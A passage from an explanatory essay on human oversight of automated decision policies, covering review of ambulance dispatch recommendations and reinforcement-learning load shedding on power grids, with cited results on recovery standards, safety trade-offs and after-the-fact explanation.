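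In the case of the two ambulances, a reviewer would load the situation at 18.42, hide the recommendation and ask several dispatchers which ambulance they would send. If most chose A, the reviewer would show them that the policy had recommended B, along with its rationale. The group would then change one fact at a time, for example by adding a second ambulance to the centre or grading the caller as life-threatening, and check that the policy switched to A. They might conclude that the policy was right but the rationale was unclear and should be rewritten, or that the rationale was accurate but the forecast was wrong and should be replaced.

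Services tend to review cases that ended badly, but a patient's outcome doesn't reliably show whether the decision was good. Reviewing a random sample of departures from the nearest-unit rule gives a fairer picture and helps the service estimate the numbers in the reading-time limit. Reviewers can judge how often the recommendation was wrong and use a simulator to estimate how many minutes were lost to the mistakes. The share of wrong recommendations that dispatchers corrected gives an upper estimate of d, since dispatchers would have noticed some of the errors without an explanation.

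### Load shedding before anyone can read

Some emergencies on an electricity grid leave no time to read an explanation. After a fault such as a short circuit, the voltage can stay too low for several seconds and may collapse, causing a blackout. Controllers can prevent this by load shedding, or disconnecting some customers so that the rest keep their supply. *Adaptive Load Shedding for Grid Emergency Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yue and Wang, 2021) describes a typical recovery standard. The voltage must be at least 70 per cent of normal as soon as the fault has been cleared, 80 per cent within 0.33 seconds, 90 per cent within 0.5 seconds and 95 per cent within 1.5 seconds.

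The 18 seconds a dispatcher could spare in the ambulance example are twelve times as long as the whole recovery period here. The formula doesn't apply in this case anyway, because an action that comes slightly too late may save nothing, so harm is not proportional to delay.

Grid companies already accept load shedding without human approval. Their relays disconnect a preset amount of load when the voltage stays below a threshold for a set time. Engineers choose these settings in advance for typical conditions, and anyone with the settings can check why a relay acted. Zhang and colleagues trained a neural network that chooses where to disconnect load according to how far each voltage is from the recovery standard. They report that in simulation it acted within milliseconds and outperformed the relays. If such a network replaced the relays, load shedding would still happen without human approval,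 but engineers could no longer read the rule behind it.

Other load shedding happens slowly enough for people to make the decision. In August 2020, California's grid operator declared an emergency and ordered utilities to disconnect about 1,000 megawatts of demand. An operator who gives such an order can use a rationale much as a dispatcher does.

People have to set limits on the fastest actions in advance. In *Data-driven Under Frequency Load Shedding Using Reinforcement Learning*, Justin and Paternain (2024) trained a policy to keep a simulated grid's frequency between 59.5 and 60.5 hertz during a set of possible faults. The policy could shed load at seven points, by up to 20 per cent at each, in steps of 5 per cent. A weight in the reward set the trade-off between safety and keeping customers connected.

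With that weight at zero, full simulations showed that the policy made 55.5 per cent of unsafe test cases safe. At the highest weight tested, it made 92.2 per cent safe but disconnected about twice as much load. Even then, about one case in 13 remained unsafe, although the policy had stayed within its limits. The results don't show whether a different action within those limits would have made the remaining cases safe.

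Limits of this kind can replace human approval of each action. Engineers and regulators can decide without time pressure how much load any area may lose, exempt hospitals from disconnection, and choose how heavily the policy weighs safety. They can also keep the old relays as a backup. But a limit on how much load the policy disconnects doesn't ensure that it disconnects the right town, and nobody can set a sensible limit for a fault they haven't anticipated.

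Explanation can begin as soon as the automatic action is over. Butt and Schäfer argue that people are too slow for emergency voltage and frequency control, but operators still have to respond to what the policy has done. Once the voltage has recovered, they must decide which customers to reconnect first and whether to expect another fault. Feature attribution can suggest which part of the grid prompted the policy's action. Operators also need to know what would happen if they reversed that action.

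A later explanation can also show engineers that the policy reacted to a faulty sensor, so they can correct the policy or switch it off before the next fault. But it can't undo the hours a town has already spent without power. So the more serious and irreversible the possible harm, the more a grid company has to rely on testing and conservative limits before it lets the policy act.
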